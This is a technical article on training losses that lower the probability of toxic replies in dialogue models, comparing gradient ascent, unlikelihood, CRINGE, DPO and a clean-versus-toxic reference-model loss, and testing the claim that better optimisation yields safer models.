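# Safety loss functions for dialogue models, and whether optimising them better lowers toxicity

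## How dialogue models are trained and why likelihood leaves toxic replies

A dialogue model is a language model that generates the next reply in a conversation based on the earlier turns. Developers usually train it to imitate human replies. Many replies people write online are insulting or worse, so the model learns to produce toxic replies too. Some researchers try to counter this by changing the training objective. Training adjusts the model to make a number, called the loss, as small as possible. A safety loss includes a term that is lower when the model is less likely to produce unsafe replies.

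In *Flatness-Aware Gradient Descent for Safe Conversational AI*, Khalatbari, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) introduced FlatGD, a training method based on the intuitive idea that minimising such a loss better will make the model safer. They took a safety loss from *Learn What NOT to Learn* (Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues, 2023) and added a penalty for steep slopes in that loss, writing that in this way "we translate better optimization to more safety". Their model gave fewer toxic replies than the four they compared it with.

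For better optimisation to reduce toxicity, it has to lower the safety loss on new conversations, and a lower safety loss has to produce fewer toxic replies. The FlatGD paper asserts both, but it asserts the second only for the safety loss, not for the ordinary training loss. That restriction is necessary because the second condition fails for the ordinary loss, as simple arithmetic shows.

Khalatbari and colleagues count profanity, threats, hate speech, violence, insults, harmful advice and various biases as toxicity. Whether a reply is toxic often depends on context. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) give the example of a reply that cheerfully tells someone to go ahead, which is harmless unless the person asked whether to hurt themselves. Agreement can also be toxic. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers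 label Reddit threads, and 90.7% of the human replies that agreed with an earlier offensive comment were labelled offensive themselves.

### Tokens, gradients and the likelihood loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the conversation so far and the part of the reply already written, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities computed for each of its tokens in turn.

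The training data consist of pairs, a context $x$ and the reply $y$ that a person gave to it. The likelihood loss for one pair is

$$L_{LM}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y_t$ for the reply's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The sum is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole reply. It is zero if the model was certain of that reply and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Whether $y$ is kind or vicious makes no difference to the formula.

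The training program minimises the loss by gradient descent. For each batch of pairs, it computes the gradient, meaning how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Developers usually train a model in two stages. They pre-train it on a very large and fairly raw collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set chosen for the task. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical case, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, which Facebook pre-trained on 1.5 billion Reddit examples and then fine-tuned on a few crowdsourced sets of conversations meant to teach it personality, empathy and the use of knowledge.

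### The minimum of the likelihood loss

Suppose the same context $x$ turns up many times in the data, and write $q(y \mid x)$ for the fraction of times that $y$ was the reply. The average loss on that context is

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first term on the right, the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the loss is lowest when the model gives every reply, toxic or not, exactly the probability it has in the data.

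Suppose a context has 100 training replies, 30 of them insults, and a model currently insults 20% of the time. If we consider only whether a reply is an insult, and write $p$ for the model's probability of insulting, the loss is $-0.3\ln p - 0.7\ln(1-p)$. This is 0.639 at $p = 0.2$ and reaches its minimum, 0.611, at $p = 0.3$. The slope at 0.2 is negative, so a step of gradient descent raises $p$, and better optimisation makes the model insult more often until it reaches 30%. A model that insults 10% of the time has a higher loss (0.765) than the original, and one that never insults has an infinite loss. Even a model that insults 40% of the time has a slightly lower loss (0.632) than the original. If the model had started at 50%, the same optimisation would have made it insult less often, because likelihood training moves the rate towards that of the data from either side.

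In practice, a model's probabilities never quite match its training data, because most contexts occur only once, so the model has to generalise from similar ones, and its weights can represent only so much. The rate of toxic replies also depends on how the system picks a reply from the probabilities. Random sampling follows those probabilities, but many chatbots use beam search, which looks for a single highly probable reply. If the 30 insults in the example were all the same two words and the 70 polite replies were all different, a perfect search would return the insult every time. Xu and colleagues ran DialoGPT, a Reddit-trained dialogue model from Microsoft, with and without a minimum reply length of 20 tokens, keeping its weights the same. On Reddit contexts, the minimum length cut the share of replies that a toxicity classifier flagged from about a fifth to 10.0%. On contexts from ConvAI2,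 a set of polite conversations between crowdworkers, it raised the share from 4.4% to 7.9%.

### What models copy from their data

Despite those complications, trained models behave much as the formula predicts. In the same experiments, the classifier flagged 16.5% of the human replies to 2,000 Reddit contexts and 19.3% of the replies from a model with only Reddit pre-training. The closeness of the two figures should not be given much weight, because the classifier makes mistakes and the model used beam search, but the model had clearly retained toxicity from its data.

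A dialogue model also copies subtler habits, such as agreeing with offensive comments. In the threads that Baheti and colleagues studied, people agreed with 42% of offensive comments but only 13% of safe ones, perhaps because people who object to an offensive comment tend not to reply. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one, though both were less offensive overall than the human repliers. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. This removed most of the swearing, but the model still produced offensive replies. Only 3.35% of these contained profanity, compared with 66.47% of the offensive human replies.

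Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, found a similar link in a much larger language model. OPT-175B produced toxic continuations more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and the researchers suspected this was because its training data included unmoderated social media text. All three models produced more toxic continuations when the prompts were more toxic.

### Training only on clean replies

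If the loss is lowest when the model matches the data distribution, the obvious remedy is to change the data. Deleting the 30 insults from the example would move the minimum to a rate of zero without a new loss. Fine-tuning BlenderBot on the crowdsourced conversations lowered the share of flagged replies from 19.3% to 10.0% on Reddit contexts and from 8.1% to 1.8% on ConvAI2 contexts. Xu and colleagues also filtered the pre-training data of smaller models. Removing every example with a flagged context or reply lowered the flagged share from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing all posts by users who often wrote toxic ones discarded far more data but lowered the share only to 11.1%, apparently because many generally civil people are occasionally toxic.

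Training on a clean data set teaches the model to imitate clean replies, but it makes toxic replies less likely only as a side effect. The model computes a score $z_j$ for each token $j$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j$ that sum to one. The gradient of the likelihood loss with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j - 1$ for the next token in the training reply and $p_j$ for every other token. Training therefore raises the score of that next token and lowers the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If one of the other tokens would open an insult and another a remark about the weather, and both have a probability of 5%, a training step lowers both scores by the same amount.

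A second difficulty is that the loss is an average over the contexts in the data, so it doesn't directly constrain replies to contexts that are missing. If a filter removes toxic user messages along with toxic replies, the model has no examples of how to answer a hostile user, and its response depends on what it learned elsewhere. Xu and colleagues note that their models often copy their input and tend to agree with it, which is a problem when the input is abusive. Khalatbari and colleagues cite this weakness of training only on clean data as one reason for the new loss in *Learn What NOT to Learn*.

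To test models against hostile users, Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to goad chatbots into unsafe replies. The resulting Bot Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) data contains 5,784 conversations, with every message labelled offensive or not. On 180 test dialogues of this kind, human judges found 57.2% of the Reddit-only model's replies acceptable, and 55.0% of those from the model with the cleaner fine-tuning, so the advantage it had in ordinary conversation disappeared. Clean fine-tuning can still help against hostile users, but Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit on unsafe topics and adversarial tests than on safe topics. In their tests of the same two models, it lowered the unsafe score about tenfold on safe topics, from 0.300 to 0.028, by less than half on unsafe ones, from 0.450 to 0.250, and by somewhat more than half on adversarial ones.

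Likelihood training can do better if the data include safe replies to toxic messages. Xu and colleagues kept the flagged examples but replaced their replies with an offer to change the subject, so that a safe answer minimises the loss in those contexts. Fine-tuning on this data raised the share of acceptable replies on the adversarial dialogues from 55.0% to 75.6%. However, the model also changed the subject in 66.1% of its replies to Reddit contexts, though hardly ever in normal chat. Likelihood training can therefore yield safer models, but only if someone chooses the right reply in advance for each kind of provocation.

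### Three senses of better optimisation

The phrase "better optimisation" can refer to three different quantities.

Training loss is the loss on the conversations used for training. Reducing it can be difficult in practice for large models. While Zhang and colleagues were training OPT-175B, the loss repeatedly diverged, and they had to restart from earlier saved weights with a lower learning rate. A low training loss alone is weak evidence that a model will do well on new conversations, since the model can reach it partly by memorising.

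Held-out loss is the same loss measured on conversations kept out of training, and the first link of the FlatGD claim concerns this loss. A low value shows that what the model has learned generalises to similar conversations, but it may not generalise to new forms of abuse. It also matters which loss is measured. The likelihood loss is usually reported as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. In the filtering experiments, the unfiltered model had a perplexity of 17.3 on ConvAI2 and both filtered models had 17.2, while the share of flagged replies differed almost threefold. The comparison is loose because perplexity was measured on polite conversations and toxicity on Reddit contexts. Still, held-out likelihood gave almost no indication of which model was safest.

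The minimum where training ends is flat if small changes to the weights raise the loss only a little, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Minima with similar training loss can differ in flatness, and FlatGD favours the flatter ones. Khalatbari and colleagues seek flatness in order to lower the safety loss on held-out data, so an experiment that only lowers the training loss further does not test their claim.

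### The datasets behind the experiments

Most experiments on safety losses need replies labelled as toxic or safe, and BAD is a common choice of dataset. About 40% of its messages are offensive, and bots wrote a third of those. The Build it Break it Fix it dataset of Dinan and colleagues contains offensive messages that crowdworkers wrote to get past a classifier, 3,000 as single messages and 3,000 as replies in a conversation, along with nine times as many safe ones. (The FlatGD paper credits this dataset to a 2016 paper on secure programming, which apparently supplied only the name of the strategy.) Khalatbari and colleagues describe ProsocialDialog as containing user messages that may be toxic but replies that are not, so a model can learn from it how to answer abuse without seeing a toxic answer. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, pairs two replies to the same prompt and records which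 is safer and, separately, which is more helpful. Many of its prompts ask for dangerous or illegal help, and an unsafe reply to these may be polite.

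## Losses that lower the probability of labelled toxic replies

Training only on clean replies does not use the labelled toxic replies in datasets such as BAD. Several losses treat these replies as negative examples and directly lower their probability. The crudest is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the likelihood loss. Unlikelihood, CRINGE and DPO lower the probability in a more controlled way. The four losses differ in how strongly they keep lowering a toxic reply's probability once it is already low, and in which replies become more likely instead.

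Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to a token of the toxic reply, and let $z$ be that token's score. The gradient of a loss with respect to $z$ measures how strongly a training step pushes that score down. The step actually changes the weights, which affect many scores at once, but this gradient is enough to compare the losses.

### Gradient ascent

Dropping the minus sign from the likelihood loss gives

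$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})$$

where $y^-$ is a toxic reply. Minimising this means maximising the likelihood loss on that reply, hence the name. The method needs only toxic replies and their contexts. The gradient on the toxic token's score is $1-p$, which approaches 1 as the token becomes rare.

*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) was an early use of such a loss in dialogue. He and Glass wrote a list of 500 malicious sentences, searched for inputs that made a small recurrent network likely to produce each one, and lowered the sentence's log-probability given that input. They derived this update from a sensible objective, the expected share of bad replies among those the model samples. For a single token, that share is $p$ and its gradient with respect to the token's logit is $p(1-p)$, which vanishes as the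 token becomes rare because the model hardly ever samples it. In their algorithm, however, the sentences come from a fixed list, so the factor $p$ disappears and the gradient is $1-p$, which does not vanish. The algorithm instead uses a stopping rule, and no longer lowers a sentence's probability once the search finds no input that makes the sentence as likely per word as ordinary replies.

Without such a rule, training keeps pushing the probability down, because $\log p$ falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied gradient ascent as a way to make a language model forget part of its training data. They found that the model's general ability soon collapsed and its output turned to gibberish. They attribute this to the constant size of the gradient, which means each step moves the model about as far as before even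 after it has stopped giving the unwanted answer. For a simple logistic regression, they proved that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps.

He and Glass found that they also had to keep training on ordinary replies with the likelihood loss. This helps preserve normal conversation, but the combined loss still has no lower bound, because the likelihood loss on ordinary replies can stay finite while $\log p$ for the toxic reply keeps falling.

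### Unlikelihood

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a bounded alternative. Their target was repetition, so the tokens they penalised were mostly ones that had already appeared in the text. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the idea to dialogue and to whole replies with a bad label, which in their case were contradictions. The loss for such a reply penalises every token in it:

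$$L_{UL}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\bigr)$$

The developer multiplies this term by a weight $\alpha$ and adds it to the likelihood loss on acceptable replies. The acceptable and unacceptable replies can come from separate collections and do not have to respond to the same contexts.

For a single token, the derivative of $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to $p$ is $1/(1-p)$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to the logit $z$ is $p(1-p)$. Their product is $p$, so the gradient of the unlikelihood loss shrinks as the token becomes less probable. The gradient of the gradient ascent loss grows instead. At $p = 0.2$, the unlikelihood loss is 0.223 and its gradient is 0.2, while the gradient ascent loss is $-1.609$ and its gradient is 0.8. At $p = 0.01$, the unlikelihood loss is 0.010 and its gradient is 0.01, while the gradient ascent loss is $-4.605$ and its gradient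 is 0.99.

A loss on the probability $P$ of the whole reply, $-\log(1-P)$, would barely train the model, although it looks more natural than a sum over tokens. A ten-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a probability of about 0.001, so the gradient would be negligible from the start of training.

The name "unlikelihood" has caused some confusion because *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a baseline that raises the log-probability of a preferred reply and lowers that of a rejected one. On summarisation prompts, this baseline produced long strings of the word "when". Lowering $\log p$ is gradient ascent on the negative log-likelihood, which differs from minimising the unlikelihood loss $-\log(1-p)$, so the failure is no evidence against that loss.

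### CRINGE

Unlikelihood loss lowers a token's probability without regard to what should replace it, whereas a contrastive loss raises the probability of a preferred token relative to the unwanted one. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang et al., 2022) uses a contrastive loss to reduce repetition, where the training text supplies the correct next token. By contrast, a toxicity label doesn't provide the reply the model should have produced instead.

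Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, get around this by sampling the replacement from the model. At each position of the toxic reply, the program takes the model's $k$ most probable tokens, leaves out the toxic one, and samples one of the others according to their probabilities. If that token has score $z^+$ and probability $p^+$, and the toxic token has $z^-$ and $p^-$, the loss is

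$$L_{Cr} = \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,z^- - z^+}\bigr) = -\log(1-r), \qquad r = \frac{p^-}{p^- + p^+}$$

This is the unlikelihood loss for a vocabulary of only two tokens. Its gradient is $r$ on the toxic token's score, $-r$ on the sampled token's score and zero on all others. The size of the gradient therefore depends on how probable the toxic token is relative to the sampled one. If both have a probability of 0.01, because the model spreads its probability over hundreds of openings, the gradient on the toxic token's score is 0.5, where unlikelihood would give 0.01.

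Like unlikelihood, CRINGE needs positive and negative examples, but they need not be paired. Its weakness is that it promotes the sampled token even when that token is no better than the one it replaces. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is good enough to offer reasonable candidates. They also repeat the training in rounds. After each round, a classifier labels the model's new replies, which then join the training data. A bad replacement can therefore become a negative example in the next round if the classifier labels it as bad.

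### DPO

DPO, or direct preference optimisation, learns from preference pairs, here a safe reply $y^+$ and a toxic reply $y^-$ to the same context. It also needs a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. For each reply, let $\rho = p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_{ref}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed its probability. The loss of Rafailov and colleagues is

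$$L_{DPO} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \rho^+ - \beta \log \rho^-\bigr)$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\beta$ is a positive constant, 0.1 by default.

The formula comes from a model of human choice, which assumes that each reply has a hidden reward and that a person prefers $y^+$ with probability $\sigma(\text{reward of } y^+ - \text{reward of } y^-)$. If a model maximises this reward subject to a penalty for straying from the reference model, the reward of a reply must equal $\beta\log\rho$ plus a term that depends only on the context. That term cancels when the rewards of two replies to the same context are subtracted. This makes DPO simpler than reinforcement learning, but it also means that the loss constrains only the difference between the two replies' values of $\beta\log\rho$.

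Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, work out the gradient by treating each reply as a single token. It is $\beta r$ on the toxic reply's score and $-\beta r$ on the safe one's, with

$$r = \frac{(\rho^-)^\beta}{(\rho^+)^\beta + (\rho^-)^\beta}$$

and the loss is once more $-\log(1-r)$. At the start of training both factors are 1, so the push is $\beta/2$ whether the toxic reply has a probability of 0.2 or 0.01. It fades only as the model moves away from the reference in the right direction.

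To bring $r$ down to 0.01, the odds of the safe reply against the toxic one must rise about 10,000-fold with $\beta = 0.5$ and about $10^{20}$-fold with $\beta = 0.1$. Over replies of 100 tokens, the larger rise takes an average change of only about 1.6-fold per token.

Zhao and colleagues object that the push on the safe reply fades along with the push on the toxic one. Once the margin is wide, DPO stops raising the safe reply, even if the model still rarely gives it. They propose to separate the two jobs, with a likelihood loss for the safe reply and another loss for the harmful one. For the latter they use the method of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, which is DPO with the preferred reply left out:

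$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\bigl(1 + (\rho^-)^\beta\bigr)$$

This loss has the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied by a factor of $2(\rho^-)^\beta/(1+(\rho^-)^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the reply becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The loss cannot go below zero. In the logistic regression of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, training with this loss makes the distance from the starting weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

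The table compares the push at the two probabilities used above. The CRINGE values assume a sampled alternative with a probability of 0.3. The DPO values assume $\beta = 0.5$, a reference model that gives the toxic reply a probability of 0.2, and a safe reply whose probability has not changed.

| Loss | Data for the toxic term | Gradient at $p = 0.2$ | Gradient at $p = 0.01$ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
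| Gradient ascent | Toxic replies | 0.80 | 0.99 | None |
| Unlikelihood | Toxic replies | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 |
| CRINGE | Toxic replies | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0 |
| DPO | Safe and toxic reply to the same context, reference model | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |

Developers multiply these losses by adjustable weights, so how much a loss changes between the two probabilities matters more than its value at either one.

### Harmless words in toxic replies

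Annotators usually label whole replies, but most words in a toxic reply are harmless. He and Glass give the example "i hate you". Suppose the model opens its reply with "i" 30% of the time, follows this with "hate" 2% of the time, and follows "i hate" with "you" 60% of the time. The unlikelihood gradients are then 0.3, 0.02 and 0.6, so the gradient is smallest for "hate", the word that makes the sentence hostile. Gradient ascent gives 0.7, 0.98 and 0.4, which penalises "hate" most but still penalises the other two words heavily. CRINGE has the same problem as unlikelihood, since a common word tends to be more probable than its sampled alternative.

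The model could avoid "i hate you" by giving zero probability to any one of its words. The token-level losses reach their minimum only when every word has zero probability in its place, including "i", which opens many harmless replies. He and Glass found that frequent words from their malicious list became improbable even in ordinary text, especially when the likelihood term had a small weight. They therefore exempted the end-of-sentence marker and six common words from the negative updates, so that in "i hate you" only "hate" lost probability.

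An exemption list works for insults that depend on an offensive word, but not for replies that are toxic only in context, such as cheerful agreement with someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. To avoid those replies, the model has to learn that otherwise harmless words are inappropriate after that particular message. It also needs non-toxic examples containing the same words to learn when they are appropriate.

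DPO avoids part of the problem. If the safe reply is "i hear you", both replies start with "i" in the same context, so that word adds the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancels when DPO subtracts one from the other. Words after the replies diverge don't cancel, so the "you" at the end of the toxic reply loses probability, as does the word before it.

### Where the removed probability goes

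Probabilities sum to one, so lowering the toxic token's probability raises the total probability of the other tokens. Each gradient ascent step raises the score of every other token $j$ in proportion to its current probability $p_j$. Tokens that are already likely therefore get the largest increase, and the least likely can lose probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is worse when the penalised token is rare.

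Suppose a toxic token has a probability of 1% and three alternatives have 62%, 31% and 6%. One step of gradient ascent applied directly to the scores, with a step size of 1, raises the first alternative to 70% and lowers the others to 26% and 4%, even though suppressing the toxic token can free at most one percentage point. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from tokens to whole sequences.

Squeezing is harmful when the most likely alternative is also toxic. Suppose 20% of replies open with an insult that annotators labelled, 15% open with an insult they missed, and the other 65% are spread evenly over 65 harmless openings. Two steps of gradient ascent lower the labelled insult to 4%, and five lower it to 0.16%. The missed insult is the most probable of the remaining openings, so it rises from 15% to 23% after two steps and 42% after five. The total share of insults falls from 35% to 27% and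 then rises to 42%, even though the loss falls at every step.

Unlikelihood pushes all the scores in the same direction as gradient ascent, because its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the labelled insult. But with the same step size, it needs about 20 steps to reduce that probability to 4% and about 500 more to reach 0.16%. The gradient shrinks as $p$ falls, so the model slows down before the harmful part of the path, though it still follows the same path.

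CRINGE raises only the score of the token it samples. This generally protects other tokens, but it can fail badly here because, with $k = 10$, the program would pick the missed insult as the replacement about five times out of eight.

If the clean data contain neither insult, the likelihood loss on clean replies reaches its minimum when the model gives both insults zero probability. The unlikelihood loss can reach its minimum at the same point, so clean replies in contexts where the model is prone to toxicity are as important as the negative examples. With gradient ascent, training can always lower the combined loss by further reducing the labelled insult's probability, whatever happens to the probabilities of other replies.

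### What DPO leaves open

The DPO loss can be low even when the model rarely gives the safe reply in a pair, so including that reply does not determine what replaces the toxic one. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives the safe reply a probability of 10% and the toxic one 20%. One trained model gives them 50% and 10%, and another gives them 1% and 0.2%. In both, the odds of the safe reply against the toxic one are ten times those in the reference model, so both have a loss of 0.095. The second model assigns the remaining 98.8% of its probability to replies that the pair contains no information about, and these could be polite, toxic or meaningless.

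*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves, for a setting with a finite set of preference pairs, that a model minimises the DPO loss if it gives zero probability to every rejected reply and more than zero to every preferred one. Such a model may still give the preferred replies almost no probability and put nearly all of it on replies that never appeared in training. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the zero-loss solutions of DPO-style losses as a line along which the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies can shrink together towards zero. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the displaced probability tends to go to other unwanted replies that were already likely.

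*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that if every reply in the data has some chance of winning a comparison, the loss is lowest when every reply keeps a probability above zero, though that probability can be tiny. If the probability of a reply that sometimes wins fell to zero, the loss would be infinite. Disagreement between annotators also limits the margin. If 95% of them prefer the safe reply, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the margin equals 0.95, and a larger margin raises it. These limits are weaker for safety data than for most preference data, because annotators almost always prefer a polite reply to a threat.

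Even where bad minima exist, training may not reach them. If gradient descent could adjust each reply's score separately, a small DPO step would always make the safe reply more likely. In a real network, the replies share weights, so both can become less likely. For this reason, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) warns against judging training only by the margin between them.

### When a lower loss means a safer model

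The FlatGD claim that better optimisation makes a model safer cannot hold for every loss that penalises toxic replies. It fails most clearly for gradient ascent. Cutting an insult from 99.9% of replies to 0.1% lowers that loss by 6.9, and so does cutting it from 0.1% to 0.0001%. The second cut affects only one reply in a thousand, while the continued training damages the rest of the model. Anyone using this loss therefore has to stop early, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues found no discernible pattern in when to stop.

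The claim that better optimisation lowers toxicity fits unlikelihood and CRINGE better. The unlikelihood loss on a token is an upper bound on that token's probability, since $-\log(1-p)$ is never smaller than $p$. The same holds for CRINGE, because $r$ is never smaller than $p^-$. Lowering either loss lowers this bound, and the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. Optimising these losses well is reasonable as long as clean replies determine where the removed probability goes.

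In DPO, a lower loss on a pair means that the safe reply has become more likely relative to the toxic one. To find out whether the model has become safer, a developer must also check how often it gives the safe reply and what other replies it produces.

Even the ceiling is a modest guarantee, because it applies only to the exact wording of the labelled reply. Almost any model gives a particular ten-word insult a very low probability, and people can phrase the same insult in countless ways. A negative example is useful mainly if lowering its probability also lowers that of similar replies the model has never seen. He and Glass saw some evidence of this, since their model also became less prone to differently worded malicious sentences on a separate list. How far the effect spreads depends on how the network generalises, which the loss formula does not determine.

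## A loss built from a clean and a toxic reference model

Unlikelihood, CRINGE and DPO apply directly to individual labelled replies. *Learn What NOT to Learn* (Khalatbari et al., 2023) instead uses labelled replies to train two reference models, a clean one that imitates safe replies and a toxic one that imitates toxic replies. It then trains the dialogue model to resemble the clean model and differ from the toxic one. Because a language model gives every possible reply some probability, the two references provide a training signal even for insults that no annotator has seen. The paper calls this loss LOT, for "Learn nOT to", and the FlatGD paper reuses it under the name Safety_loss.

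### The three models

The developer first fine-tunes one pre-trained model on safe replies and another on toxic replies. BAD's training set, for example, has 42,049 messages labelled safe and 27,225 labelled offensive. The developer then freezes the weights of both reference models and fine-tunes the dialogue model. In the FlatGD experiments, all three models started as the same 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot.

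Write $p_\theta$ for the dialogue model's probabilities in a given context, and $p^c$ and $p^\tau$ for those of the clean and toxic models. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = w_0\,L_{LM}(\theta) + w_c\,\mathrm{JS}(p_\theta, p^c) - w_\tau\,\mathrm{JS}(p_\theta, p^\tau)$$

where the three $w$'s are positive weights and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

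The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. It is zero when they are identical and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2$ or about 0.693 nats, when they have no reply in common. Moving away from the toxic model can therefore never lower the loss by more than $0.693\,w_\tau$, so the whole loss has a lower bound, unlike the loss used in gradient ascent.

Training needs enough memory for three models. As Khalatbari and colleagues note in the FlatGD paper, the references can be smaller than the dialogue model, but all three must split text into the same tokens so that their probabilities can be compared. After training, the developer can discard the references, and the chatbot runs as fast as before. Methods such as DExperts, which also uses a clean and a toxic model, combine the models' scores while the chatbot is writing, so they must keep every model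 in memory.

### Why Jensen-Shannon rather than Kullback-Leibler

Khalatbari and colleagues say they made this choice because the Kullback-Leibler divergence can be infinite, which would disrupt training, and because it depends on the order of its arguments. In the three-reply example below, the divergence from the dialogue model to the clean one is 0.325 nats, and in the other direction it is 0.202 nats. If the clean model never produced insults, the first figure would be infinite.

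Neither reason is decisive. Language models never give a token zero probability, so the divergence can be large but not infinite. A developer can also pick one order and use it consistently. The order used in both papers, with the dialogue model first, even suits a safety loss, because it heavily penalises the dialogue model for replies that the clean model would almost never give.

A stronger argument concerns the subtraction. With equal weights and the dialogue model first, the two Kullback-Leibler terms combine into

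$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\ln\frac{p^\tau(y)}{p^c(y)}$$

This is linear in the model's probabilities, so its minimum puts all the probability on the single reply with the highest ratio of clean to toxic probability. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, that could be a very unlikely token, with a probability of one in a million under the clean model and one in ten billion under the toxic model. With Jensen-Shannon, such a token has almost no advantage once the dialogue model gives it a probability well above one in a million, because that probability then dominates both averages. The likelihood term would also help prevent this collapse, which may be one reason the Kullback-Leibler version was nearly as safe in the LOT experiments.

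The order of the arguments in a divergence affects what a small model learns when it is trained to copy a large one. According to *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023), using the divergence from the large model to the small one makes the small model spread its probability too thinly, because it is penalised heavily for missing anything the large model might write. The reverse order makes it concentrate its probability on a few outputs. The effect of Jensen-Shannon divergence is between these two, and on a task of turning data tables into text it scored 46.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written texts, slightly above the 46.2 and 45.6 of the other two.

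Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, compared the divergences more directly. They made language models forget certain facts by pulling their answers towards "No idea", while a second term kept other answers close to those of the original model. If the model gives the desired token a probability of $q$, the gradient over all the token scores has total size $2(1-q)$ with Kullback-Leibler and $q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$ with Jensen-Shannon. At $q = 0.01$ these are 1.98 and 0.046. The second term has no gradient at the start, because the model still equals the original, so a large initial gradient from the first term damages the model before the second term can counteract it.

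In Singh and colleagues' main test, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, both versions removed nearly all the targeted facts. But when a judge compared general answers with those of the original model, the Jensen-Shannon version had a win rate of 0.48 and the Kullback-Leibler version 0.36, where 0.5 means no loss of quality. This supports LOT's pull towards the clean model, but it is weaker evidence for the push away from the toxic one, because Singh and colleagues add divergences and never subtract one. Jensen-Shannon's gentle start is also a drawback for safety training, because if the clean model prefers a reply that the dialogue model almost never gives, Jensen-Shannon barely raises that reply's probability.

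### One update in a three-reply example

Suppose a user's message has only three possible replies, one polite, one evasive and one insulting. The table gives the probability of each reply under the three models and under the dialogue model after one training step.

| Reply | Dialogue model | Clean model | Toxic model | Dialogue model after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.551 |
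| Evasive | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.202 |
| Insult | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.248 |

The average of the dialogue and clean models is (0.6, 0.225, 0.175). The Kullback-Leibler divergence to this average is 0.047 nats from the dialogue model and 0.072 nats from the clean model, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models is 0.059 nats. The average of the dialogue and toxic models is (0.35, 0.15, 0.5). Both Kullback-Leibler divergences to this average are 0.083 nats, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is also 0.083 nats. The dialogue model is therefore closer to the clean model than to the toxic one, even though it produces insults six times as often as the clean one.

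Let both divergences have a weight of 1, and suppose that the training replies to this message have the same proportions as the dialogue model's replies. The likelihood loss is then already at its minimum and exerts no push on average. The gradient of the other two terms with respect to the score $z_i$ of reply $i$ is

$$p_i\,(g_i - \bar g), \qquad g_i = \tfrac12\ln\frac{p_i + p^\tau_i}{p_i + p^c_i}$$

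where $p_i$ is the dialogue model's probability and $\bar g$ is the average of the $g$'s weighted by those probabilities. A reply has a positive $g$ if the toxic model gives it more often than the clean model does. Here the gradient is 0.163 for the insult, $-0.126$ for the polite reply and $-0.037$ for the evasive one. One step of size 1 on the scores lowers the insult from 30% to 24.8%. Most of the freed probability goes to the polite reply. The divergence from the clean model falls to 0.042 and the divergence from the toxic model rises to 0.108.

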